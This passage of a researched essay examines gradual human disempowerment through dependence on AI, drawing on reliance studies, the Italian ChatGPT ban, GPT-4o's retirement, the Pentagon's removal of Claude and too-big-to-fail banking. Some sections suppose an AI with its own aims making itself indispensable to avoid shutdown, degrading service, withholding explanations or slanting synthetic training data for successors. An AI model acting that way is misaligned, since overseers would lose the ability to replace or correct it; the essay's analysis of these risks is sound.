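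*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* challenges the claim about ownership with a different historical example, the industrial revolution. Factory owners started with much less wealth than landowners but soon overtook them, because the new kind of capital earned far higher returns. In the same way, people who own shares and houses today might fall behind the owners of whatever AI makes valuable. But the factory owners were people too, so the example better explains how one group of owners could displace another than how everyone could lose out.

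Kulveit's later post *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* describes how objections shift from one safeguard to the next. People who hear that workers will lose economic power reply that the state will redistribute wealth. If they hear that the state may stop caring about its citizens, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will hold it to account. Each reply is reasonable, but all these protections weaken together as people are needed less. This is a fair criticism of relying on a single safeguard, but it does not show that all of them will fail. For example, a state that has already given its citizens shares in AI companies would find it harder to ignore them later.

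Jedlička objects that these scenarios leave out people who fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI during its 2023 strike. Jedlička expects displaced professionals to organise better than many earlier workers, and the outcome to differ between Europe, China and the United States. Jedlička acknowledges that the early revolts had little lasting direct effect. A strike also works only while the employer still needs the strikers, and in 2023 studios could not yet make films without writers.

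### When a provider steers

Under the most convincing criticisms, a small group of people stays in control, and the companies that supply AI are obvious candidates. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the argument much more persuasive if owners and AI developers keep their power while everyone else loses it. Owners and developers need not plan this, because they can let markets run and collect the benefits.

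A provider that did set out to become indispensable could speed up each step, even with an obedient model. It could sell to the hospitals below cost until their billing clerks had left. It could also store patients' and managers' histories in a format no rival could read, retire older versions that customers might otherwise have kept, and lobby for certification rules that favored its own model. Jedlička observes that the leading AI companies already have influence over legislators.

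A model's obedience could even strengthen its provider's position. People often suggest AI advisers as a safeguard against disempowerment, but in a post Kulveit questions whose advisers they would be, because a powerful company or government will probably have built them. If the hospitals ask their model how to run the next tender for an AI contract, the company that trained the model has a financial interest in its answer. The company could train the model to favour incumbents slightly, and managers used to taking its advice might never ask for a second opinion.

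Competition limits this strategy. The MIRI essay notes that most AI users readily switch to a better model, and a rival that wants the hospitals' business has a strong incentive to pay for the switch. The strategy therefore works best for a provider where switching requires something a rival cannot simply buy, such as a regulator's approval or the return of experienced nurses.

### When the AI system has aims of its own

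The main claim of *Takeover Not Required* is that an AI system with its own aims could benefit from people's dependence on it without having sought that dependence. A future system capable enough to threaten humanity would probably be the best one available, and people give the best available system as much work as they can. It would not need to seize the power grid or the banks, because people would already have put it in charge of them. Shutting it down would then require many countries to agree on an enormous sacrifice while experts still disagreed about the danger.

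The essay deliberately leaves out how an AI system would acquire aims that conflict with people's interests. It explains why a system with such aims might be in a strong position, but gives no reason to think that the hospitals' triage model has any aims beyond triage.

A system might also seek to become needed. It could give answers without explaining them, so that the nurses never learned, or recommend that the hospitals cancel their backup software. Besides having such aims, the system would need a way to vary its service, as Frederick the Great's officials could, and its aims would have to persist across copies and versions. A hospital uses many copies at once, and a dependence that takes five years to develop would not serve the aims of a copy that handled Monday's patients unless those aims included what later copies and versions will be able to do.

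### Do models encourage people to depend on them?

Researchers have begun to measure whether models foster reliance, though not why. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. (Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.) They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest. In a check, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale.

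Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues tracked dependency as a separate factor that might make harm more likely. In the severe cases, people wrote that they could not function without the AI, and some asked it whether to shower or eat first. Among 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependency, about a quarter involved people whose other sources of support had collapsed. Some users avoided therapists or relatives even though Claude had recommended them. A model trying to make itself indispensable would have discouraged that contact. The study covered single conversations, so it could not establish whether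 these people would have coped for a day without Claude.

More worryingly, in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A provider that trained its models to win such ratings might produce models that encourage dependence, without the provider or the model intending it. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores a model's answers during standard training. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make such answers much more or less common.

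Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models with 3,000 artificial requests, 500 for each of six behaviours. The newest models included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, all of which providers have since superseded. One AI model wrote the requests and another graded the answers. Its grades agreed moderately well with those of 468 human raters. Three of the behaviours bear directly on dependence:

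| Behaviour | Average score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving important life decisions to the user | 39.2% | Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, xAI's 17.8% |
| Helping students to work out an answer themselves | 33.5% | Claude Opus 4.1 scored 62.0%, GPT-5 42.9% |
| Declining to become, say, the user's boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 12.7% |

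Low scores mean that models often gave answers that could encourage reliance. But the simulated users had asked for a decision or a relationship, so many models may have been following the request. Each test was also a single exchange, too short for a habit to form.

Neither study shows a model cultivating dependence to avoid replacement, and neither tested for it. A test would have to vary the threat of replacement. Researchers could ask many copies of a model to each write a triage manual for nurses, tell half of them that the hospital will stop using the model once the nurses have learned the manual, and see whether those copies write worse manuals than the others.

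### Models come and go faster than dependence builds

On one view, no single AI model lasts long enough to become indispensable, though the company providing it can. Providers replace their models often: *HumanAgencyBench* included two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dated four months apart, in June and October 2024. A hospital might take five years to lose its nurses and become dependent on AI, and it might go through ten models in that time. Its contract, data and habits would tie it to the provider, which could switch off any one of those models.

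The scores for declining relationships support this objection. Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored around 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7%. A behaviour that affects how attached people become almost reversed within one generation of the same product. This isn't conclusive, because a model's behaviour could change while its aims stay the same, but it suggests that a provider's next model can be very different from its last.

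Successive models may share aims because a company tends to reuse its data and methods. Jedlička uses the term "foundational imprints" for early training decisions that leave traces in later models. Models also help make their successors. Sharma and colleagues note that training now often includes synthetic data, which is text generated by AI systems, and a model with aims of its own might slant the examples it wrote for the next one. The slant would have to survive the rest of the training without the engineers noticing it.

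The same process could work in people's favour. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that models with roughly the right aims would help researchers build successors with better aims, and that those successors would help even more. If so, slightly wrong aims might not last long, and the danger would come mainly from models whose aims were already bad enough that they would sabotage this work.

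Some users would resist replacement on a model's behalf. Among 4,150 conversations that showed moderate or severe attachment to Claude, Sharma and colleagues found people who treated it as a husband or girlfriend and kept "memory files" to preserve its identity between conversations. Most were attached to the AI itself rather than to a character they had invented for it, so they might not accept a new version as a substitute. Such users could make a provider hesitate to retire a popular chatbot, but hospitals are unlikely to form such attachments to triage software.

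A model could also inherit a position it did nothing to create. Suppose the hospitals' first nine models had no aims of their own and did their work so well that the nurses left. A tenth model that did have its own aims would then take over a job that people can no longer do. It would need only a way to vary its service and enough time before anyone noticed, even if none of the earlier models had shared its aims. The hospitals could still go back to the ninth model if the provider had kept it available.

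## What has happened when people lost access to AI they relied on?

The surest way to learn whether people depend on an AI system, or merely use it a lot, is to take it away and see how they manage. Researchers have done this with small groups of volunteers. Regulators, companies and governments have cut off access for far more people, though not for research. The best-documented large case is the American military's removal of Claude in 2026.

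### Four days without a chatbot

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 11 people in South Korea to give up language models for four working days in a row. They picked volunteers who used the models often and showed signs of depending on them. One person did not follow the rules, which left six students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. The ten kept a diary of the moments when they wanted to use a model, and each gave an interview of about an hour afterwards.

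Participants managed without the models, with some discomfort. Web searches felt like hard work. Some participants put tasks off until the study was over, and one graduate student stopped polishing the English in emails to a professor. One teacher took so much longer to find materials that she had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Participants were reluctant to bother other people with questions, although two of those who did ask found people more helpful than the models. They also said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

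Most of this is reliance, since the work still got done, though more slowly or a little worse, but some of it looks more like dependence. The developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug", and one undergraduate said she had never written code without ChatGPT and would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week. People who could not do their work without a model had a good reason not to volunteer, so the study may have missed the most dependent users, even though it targeted heavy users.

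Four days is also short enough to wait out, and the researchers did not measure how much work the participants produced. The participants wrote 200 diary entries in total, exactly the minimum of five a day the researchers asked for, so the count does not measure how often they missed the models.

Several participants worried mainly about falling behind people who still had AI. One said that anyone who avoids it is the only one losing out. An army that gave up AI while its enemies kept it would also risk falling behind.

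### Endoscopists who went back to working alone

All ten participants believed that language models had held back their skills, but people are poor judges of their own abilities. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured doctors' skill directly in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. They studied four Polish clinics that began using AI at the end of 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. The clinics then did some examinations with the AI and some without it, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

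The usual measure of colonoscopy quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth that could turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the AI caused the fall, a few months of part-time help made experts noticeably worse at a task they had done for years.

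There is considerable doubt about whether using AI made the doctors less skilled. The researchers observed the clinics rather than assigning doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so something else may have changed at the same time. Two figures suggest that it did. The doctors found growths in only 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, which is also below their old unassisted rate. A loss of skill would not explain that unless the AI was of little help. The clinics also carried out many more examinations in the second period, 1,382 in all, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried.

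If the whole six-point fall was real, patients faced a higher risk that a doctor would miss something, which is a serious loss, but the clinics kept working without the AI. The study does not show what would happen after ten years, or to doctors who had trained with the AI from the start and had no earlier skill to go back to.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 because it objected to how OpenAI collected personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian users for four weeks, until it had answered the objections. ChatGPT was only four months old, so the ban is not a guide to what would happen now. But it gave economists an unusually clean natural experiment, because Italian programmers suddenly lost the tool while programmers in neighbouring countries kept it.

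In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, France and Portugal. They counted each person's code contributions in the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban, and the four weeks after it. They then compared the change in Italy with the change among similar users in the other two countries.

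Output in Italy fell by 6.4%. The average Italian user made about six contributions a week, so this was a loss of roughly two every five weeks. Nearly all the measurable loss was among novices, the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. Their output fell by 15.2%, while the change among more experienced users was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence of lasting harm is weak. Bonabi and colleagues take it as a sign of lasting disruption that novices had not fully recovered a month after the ban ended, but by then the difference from their earlier output was no longer statistically significant.

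Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban and found almost the reverse for beginners. They followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the first four working days of the ban. Less experienced Italian users became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two days, and the quality of their work rose too. Experienced users' output did not change overall, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs.

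Beginners may have improved without ChatGPT because its programming answers were often wrong at the time. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Losing access may have saved beginners the hours they would have spent on faulty code. If so, the benefit of losing AI should have shrunk as models improved.

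Bonabi and colleagues explain the disagreement by noting that software takes longer than four days to build. This can only be part of the answer, because their own figures show Italian output down by about 8% in the first week. The two teams also used different measures. One counted contributions, while the other recorded whether a person had made any that day. A beginner who made one small change a day for five days, instead of five changes in one day, would look more productive on the second measure but not on the first.

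The teams disagree about what Italians could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues reply that Bard didn't launch in the European Union until July 2023, and Claude not until May 2024. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes lines of code, remained available, but output fell both in programming languages it supported and in those it didn't. Some people got round the ban with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, so the effect of losing ChatGPT may have been larger than either team measured.

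Both studies found that experienced programmers coped with the ban. They had learned to program before ChatGPT existed, so they could fall back on their own skills, and four months was too short a time to erode those skills. A ban today would also affect people who became programmers when AI was already doing much of the coding. The novices of 2023 are a closer comparison for them, but the evidence on novices is disputed.

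### Users who wanted one particular model back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. The new model was better on most measures, but many users missed GPT-4o's warmth, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within a day Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and OpenAI did so within the week.

In this case the customers had the leverage. They could cancel their subscriptions and complain in public, and OpenAI made a temporary concession that it had not planned. In January 2026 it announced that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week, so 0.1% was probably still hundreds of thousands of people. Many of them protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

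For most of these users the loss was emotional, and better models could do the practical work. This attachment can delay a model's removal by months when the provider has other reasons to keep its customers happy. But it did not keep GPT-4o available permanently, and it gave OpenAI no reason to keep the model once few people were paying to use it.

### Claude on classified networks

The Pentagon had far more at stake. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the department's security checks for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on classified networks. Staff used it partly through software from Palantir, a defence company whose Maven Smart System analyses intelligence and helps commanders choose targets.

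Claude had a narrow role. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used it more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. It sat on top of older software, summarised large amounts of raw information, and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, worth up to $200 million. The company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a model it could use for "all lawful purposes" and thought the law and its commanders, not a supplier, should set the limits. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), published in mid-February, an official who complained about the company's ideology conceded that Claude would be hard to replace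 quickly. The official said the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government work.

Anthropic was therefore the only supplier already in place, and its customer had admitted this to a journalist. It asked for two restrictions and no extra money, but the government still refused. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and heise's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reports that the time allowed for switching was six months.

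The formal notice followed in early March. DW reported that military contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they could still use it in other work. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its own models on the classified networks.

The Pentagon said the designation took effect immediately, but the military kept using Claude. Capital Brief's McNamee, citing The Washington Post, reported that Claude was still a key part of the American campaign in Iran, where Maven was using it to help identify and rank targets, and that the military would keep it until a replacement was ready. The government would probably not have kept using a declared security risk during a war if it could easily have done without it, so the continued use is better evidence of dependence than anything either side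 said in the dispute.

### Seven months to remove it

Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude depended on what people meant by replacing it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the model itself was simple and would take minutes. But any new model first had to pass security reviews, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". People then had to rebuild whatever they had connected to Claude.

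Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven because it had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make many of the software's prompts and automated workflows, according to Air Force Times. Palantir's Maven-related contracts have a potential value of more than $1 billion. The Pentagon also told its contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic's products and to start phasing them out, WDEZ reported, which suggests that officials did not know the full extent of that reliance when they gave the order.

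A Pentagon technologist told Air Force Times that some staff were "slow-rolling" the move away from Claude because they were still using it to build workflows. Developers did not want to lose the AI agents they had made to search large amounts of data. One official, quoted by Fine Day Radio, thought the exercise wasteful and said that people were complying to protect their careers. Staff were now doing some of Claude's former data searches by hand, in programs such as Microsoft Excel. A more senior official said that developers should not depend on one tool.

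Kahn worried instead that people might over-trust the new model most just after the switch, a risk that would not appear in any timetable. People who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers to check twice, but they would go on looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Some parts of the military moved much faster than others. On 20 March, three weeks after the order, a Marine Corps colonel said the corps would not be using Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). The Pentagon as a whole missed its end-of-August deadline. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the work had moved off Anthropic and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

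Michael, who had led the failed negotiations, also admitted that, apart from the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by becoming "solely reliant on one model". He was concerned more about quality than threats. He said the industry's leader can change every month, maybe every week, so a military tied to one supplier could be stuck with an inferior product.

By 12 October the Pentagon had confirmed that it no longer used Anthropic's products. The BBC reported this first, and 吳 (2026) summarised its report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*. Several sources told the BBC that the military had kept using Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran. A former defence official said that such systems are not plug-and-play, and that removing one after integrating it is painful.

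This seems to conflict with Michael's statement in September that "all" of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Both accounts could be true. In 吳's summary, the BBC's sources describe work much like Maven's, sorting satellite and drone images and helping to identify targets, but they do not name the system, so Claude may have remained in use in the other 10%. Or Michael may have exaggerated, since he had an interest in making the change look easy. The BBC's anonymous sources may have had motives too. The two accounts differ by several months on when the most sensitive work moved, but in both, the military was still using Claude for something in September, after the deadline.

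Michael claimed that the change had "been great". He said soldiers who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT in Maven liked them much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. But another official told Vincent that tasks that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. Much of that gap comes from the systems around the model. GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work, did not let this official build agents or connect a model to an inbox, so restoring Claude would not have closed the gap.

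### The courts and the power to switch off

The government had used two different laws against Anthropic, and courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, permanently blocked one set of measures. According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), she ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish the company for refusing its terms and saying so publicly. A month later, an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon on its designation of Anthropic under the other law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

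The appeals panel split two to one. The dissenting judge thought the law was meant for suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, rather than for a contractor openly enforcing its own terms, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider in October. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider...*. The two courts disagreed about how severely a government may punish a supplier that refuses its demands, which matters to any provider thinking of using its position against a government. Neither court was deciding whether the Pentagon had to keep Claude.

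In June a presidential memo also barred providers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on unless the government approved first, Constantin reported. These are the strongest threats providers have, and the government evidently thought the danger was real. A hospital can't impose such a rule on its supplier and would have to negotiate a similar promise in its contract.

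On 12 June, in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Constantin reported that developers in India lost both models overnight. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but took more than seven.

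The order covered two models, so customers could switch to Anthropic's less capable ones or to another company's, and those who could wait had to wait less than three weeks. The episode was therefore a mild test of dependence, but it shows more about who can take a model away. The Indian developers and Anthropic had no dispute with each other. The developers lost access because of a decision by a government that neither side controlled, and no clause in their contracts could have prevented it. Someone deciding how far to trust a provider therefore also has to consider the government that provider answers to.

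### Dependent on Claude, but able to leave it

For at least part of 2026, the Pentagon depended on Claude in the strict sense. It had no good alternative ready in March, and it accepted the embarrassment of fighting a war with the help of a product it had declared unsafe because losing Claude immediately would have been worse. Replacing Claude took seven months, a partial rebuild of Maven and a lot of staff time.

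But the delay makes the dependence look greater than it was. Some of it was ordinary Pentagon slowness, which would have held up any change of software. Some came from people who preferred Claude and were in no hurry to switch, which is a weaker form of dependence than needing it. The six-month allowance may also have slowed the change, since few offices finish such work early.

It is harder to argue that the AI was indispensable. The complaints that reached journalists were about slower searches, lost agents and wasted effort, and none described an essential function stopping. Rivals that were "just behind" in February had caught up enough by September that Michael boasted about them. Even if he overstated how good the new models were, the military kept operating, and the government could outlast the other side, as it had in the air traffic controllers' strike.

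The Pentagon had advantages that the ten hospitals would lack. OpenAI wanted its business badly enough to announce a deal within hours, and Google and xAI followed. The Pentagon could also order its contractors to cooperate. Most importantly, it chose to leave, and it kept using Claude on its networks until it was ready. A provider might cut off the hospitals before they were ready, and they would then have to find nurses that night. No case so far shows what happens when a provider suddenly cuts off a large customer that has let its own staff go.

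The cases also provide very little evidence about leverage held by an AI system itself. The resistance at the Pentagon came from developers and analysts, and the protests over GPT-4o came from its users. Nobody has reported that Claude or GPT-4o did anything to make its own removal harder, although a model could benefit from people's loyalty without doing anything.

Dependence on AI as a whole remains almost untested, because people who lost one system could usually switch to another. The Pentagon replaced Claude with ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and GPT-4o's users got GPT-5. In the diary study, too, one participant said that switching from ChatGPT to Grok for a second opinion was easier than asking a person. The Pentagon was also relying more and more on AI in general while it removed Claude. One official told Vincent that staff had to run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing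 it into the office.

The Polish doctors and the Italian programmers had to fall back on human skill, but they had acquired it before the AI arrived, and each group lost only one tool for one kind of work. A better test would be a day when many AI services failed together. Something slightly similar happened in November 2025, when a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. According to Oh and colleagues, news reports at the time described office workers who were stuck without ChatGPT. The outage lasted only hours, so most of them could wait. But competing AI services can share a supplier like Cloudflare, and a fault there can disrupt them at the same time.

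## What does too-big-to-fail regulation teach about AI?

Anthropic stayed in business throughout its dispute with the Pentagon, which is partly why the military could take seven months to stop using its AI. A provider that ran out of money might give its customers far less time, and a government that feared the consequences might pay to keep it in business. Governments have faced this choice with banks for decades. A bank is *too big to fail* if its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to rescue it.

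### How an expected rescue helps a bank

The phrase "too big to fail" became common after the near-collapse of Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the United States. By May 1984 it had made many bad loans, and large depositors were withdrawing their money. Federal insurance covered only the first $100,000 of a deposit, but regulators promised to protect every depositor and general creditor in full. The government later took over about 80% of the bank, and shareholders lost almost everything, while lenders lost nothing. That September a senior regulator indicated to Congress that the government would not let any of the 11 largest banks fail. This gave anyone who lent to those banks reason to expect the same protection, without the banks having to ask for it.

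This unwritten promise is called an *implicit guarantee*. It is worth money to a bank because lenders accept a lower interest rate from a borrower they expect the government to save. CORE Econ's *Too big to fail*, a teaching unit for economics students, breaks the saving into three parts:

Saving = chance of distress × chance of a rescue in distress × (loss without a rescue − loss with one)

Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of getting into distress each year, and its lenders would lose 40% of their money unless the government rescued it. If they expected no rescue, they would charge an extra 0.8 percentage points of interest to cover the risk. If they think a rescue is 75% likely and would repay them in full, they need only 0.2 points. The bank saves 0.6 points, or $3 billion a year on debts of $500 billion.

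If the bank then doubles its chance of distress to 4%, its lenders will ask for only another 0.2 points, instead of the 0.8 they would have added without the guarantee. This creates *moral hazard*: the bank is tempted to take more risk because somebody else will bear part of the loss. The guarantee also rewards growth, since a government is more likely to rescue a bigger bank.

Economists can only estimate how much the guarantee lowers a bank's borrowing costs, because nobody can observe what the bank would pay without it. CORE Econ reports 106 estimates from 19 studies, covering 2007 to 2018, which range from about zero to 3.5 percentage points. At the top of that range, losing the guarantee could double a large bank's borrowing costs. The estimates were highest during the financial crisis, when lenders thought banks were more likely to get into trouble and more likely to be rescued.

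In 2008 the American government rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Then, in September, it let another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, go bankrupt, and panic spread through the financial system. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG, and in October Congress authorised $700 billion for the financial industry. Officials feared that doing nothing would wreck the economy, and they gave the firms they rescued very favourable terms, according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*.

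In the terms of the hospital example, the government would concede almost anything because its best alternative to paying was so bad. A bank in that position never has to make a threat, because officials can work out for themselves how much harm refusing would do.

### What governments changed after 2008

The reforms that followed tried to make failure less likely and rescue less necessary. The simplest is a capital surcharge, which requires the world's most important banks to have extra capital. Capital is the money a bank has raised from shareholders or kept from its profits, and it absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. Regulators sort these banks into five groups, and the surcharge rises from 1% of risk-weighted assets in the lowest group to 3.5% in the highest. They keep the highest group empty to discourage banks from growing into it.

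If losses exceed a bank's capital, its loss-absorbing debt covers the next losses. Investors buy this debt knowing that the authorities can cancel it or turn it into shares if the bank fails, a step called a *bail-in*. The former lenders then own the bank, which has less debt and new capital, and taxpayers have paid nothing. These investors should also charge a risky bank more interest from the start, which restores some of the discipline that the implicit guarantee removed.

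Keeping payments moving while a bank changes hands takes planning as well as money, so large banks have to prepare a *resolution plan*, or living will, for winding up the firm while its essential functions continue. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also created an orderly liquidation procedure that lets a federal agency take over a large failing financial company, dismiss its managers and impose the losses on shareholders and creditors. In the formula above, capital lowers the chance of distress, while loss-absorbing debt and resolution plans lower the chance of a rescue.

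In its final evaluation of these reforms for banks (2021), the Financial Stability Board (FSB) concluded that banks had become more resilient and easier to wind up, and that the benefits to society exceeded the costs. But few banks had gone through resolution in the previous decade, so the FSB had to rely on indirect evidence, such as the prices investors paid for bank debt.

Some of that evidence was less encouraging. The FSB's earlier consultation draft, *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), found that large banks' funding advantage had fallen since 2012 but was still at least as big as before the crisis, though the FSB warned that pre-crisis prices may have understated the risks. The largest global banks also still had an average of more than a thousand subsidiaries in over 40 jurisdictions, which would make any resolution plan hard to carry out. The economist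 Martin Hellwig responded to the draft in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* (2021). He accepted that governments had made progress but saw important gaps, including uncertainty about who would fund a bank during resolution and whether politicians would allow resolution at all.

### The plan Switzerland did not use

In March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready for Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks, and chose not to use it. Customers had been withdrawing money since the previous autumn. On Wednesday 15 March, officials announced that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements. By Sunday it was no longer viable because it was running out of cash.

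According to the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), the plan would have wiped out shareholders that Sunday, turned more than 50 billion Swiss francs of debt into shares, and brought in new managers. The bank would have reopened on Monday with capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, an extraordinarily high level. Foreign regulators had seen near-final documents and said they were ready to help.

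Instead, the government helped UBS, a rival bank, buy Credit Suisse. An emergency decree denied both banks' shareholders a vote on the merger. Credit Suisse's owners received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs. The state agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS bore the first 5 billion, and the central bank offered two lending facilities of up to 100 billion francs each. Taxpayers were lucky that UBS gave up the guarantee in August and that the emergency loans were repaid.

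Switzerland's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, did not want her country to be the first to experiment with closing a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). Every other government has the same reason to let someone else go first. The FSB was too generous in maintaining that the episode proved the system sound because the Swiss had a workable alternative, since having a plan does not mean a government will use it. Lenders to other large banks saw the Swiss government choose a deal backed by public money even though it had a finished plan for closing the bank, months of preparation and foreign support.

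But an unused plan can still be useful. The Swiss regulator said it would have gone ahead with the resolution if the merger talks had failed, so the government had a much better fallback than in 2008. A hospital that keeps some triage nurses has the same advantage when it negotiates with its AI provider, even if it never sends them back to the emergency room.

The American banks that failed that spring were less prepared for failure. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank were not on the global list, yet officials protected all their depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit. The FSB attributes that decision less to the banks' size than to their similarity to other banks, whose customers might also have panicked.

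### Could an AI provider be too big to fail?

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, meaning government support if things went wrong. She cited AI's importance to the economy and to competition with China. After a public outcry, she withdrew the remark. Sam Altman also backed away from the idea, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no bailout.

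The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, argues that OpenAI gains more from seeming too big to fail than from an actual bailout. Investors and foreign governments are more willing to sign deals with a company they think Washington will protect, and politicians hesitate to end policies that support it. On this view, Friar erred by voicing the idea, because that forced the White House to reject it. Banks profited from their implicit guarantee in the same way, without anyone having to discuss it.

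A few weeks later Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. He had ruled out saving one company, but this was an argument for saving the industry. In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another too-big-to-fail sector (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’*). By then large technology companies had committed to spend nearly $2.4 trillion, much of the construction relied on debt, and chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers had invested in one another.

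Three months later, a market crash wiped out about $3 trillion. President Trump blamed the Democrats' success in the midterm elections, but *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) points out that AI shares had been falling for weeks. In October the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal's assessment that a full bust would hurt the American economy, though economists disagree about how much.

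Leicht doubts that a bailout would follow. Governments usually rescue companies for their jobs or their strategic value. American carmakers employed many people in politically important Michigan in 2008, and Lockheed was making weapons when Congress rescued it in 1971. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, and a crash would cast doubt on the claim that the country could not do without the company. Other firms could take over its chips and data centres, whereas a car factory is expensive to convert. A bailout would also be unpopular.

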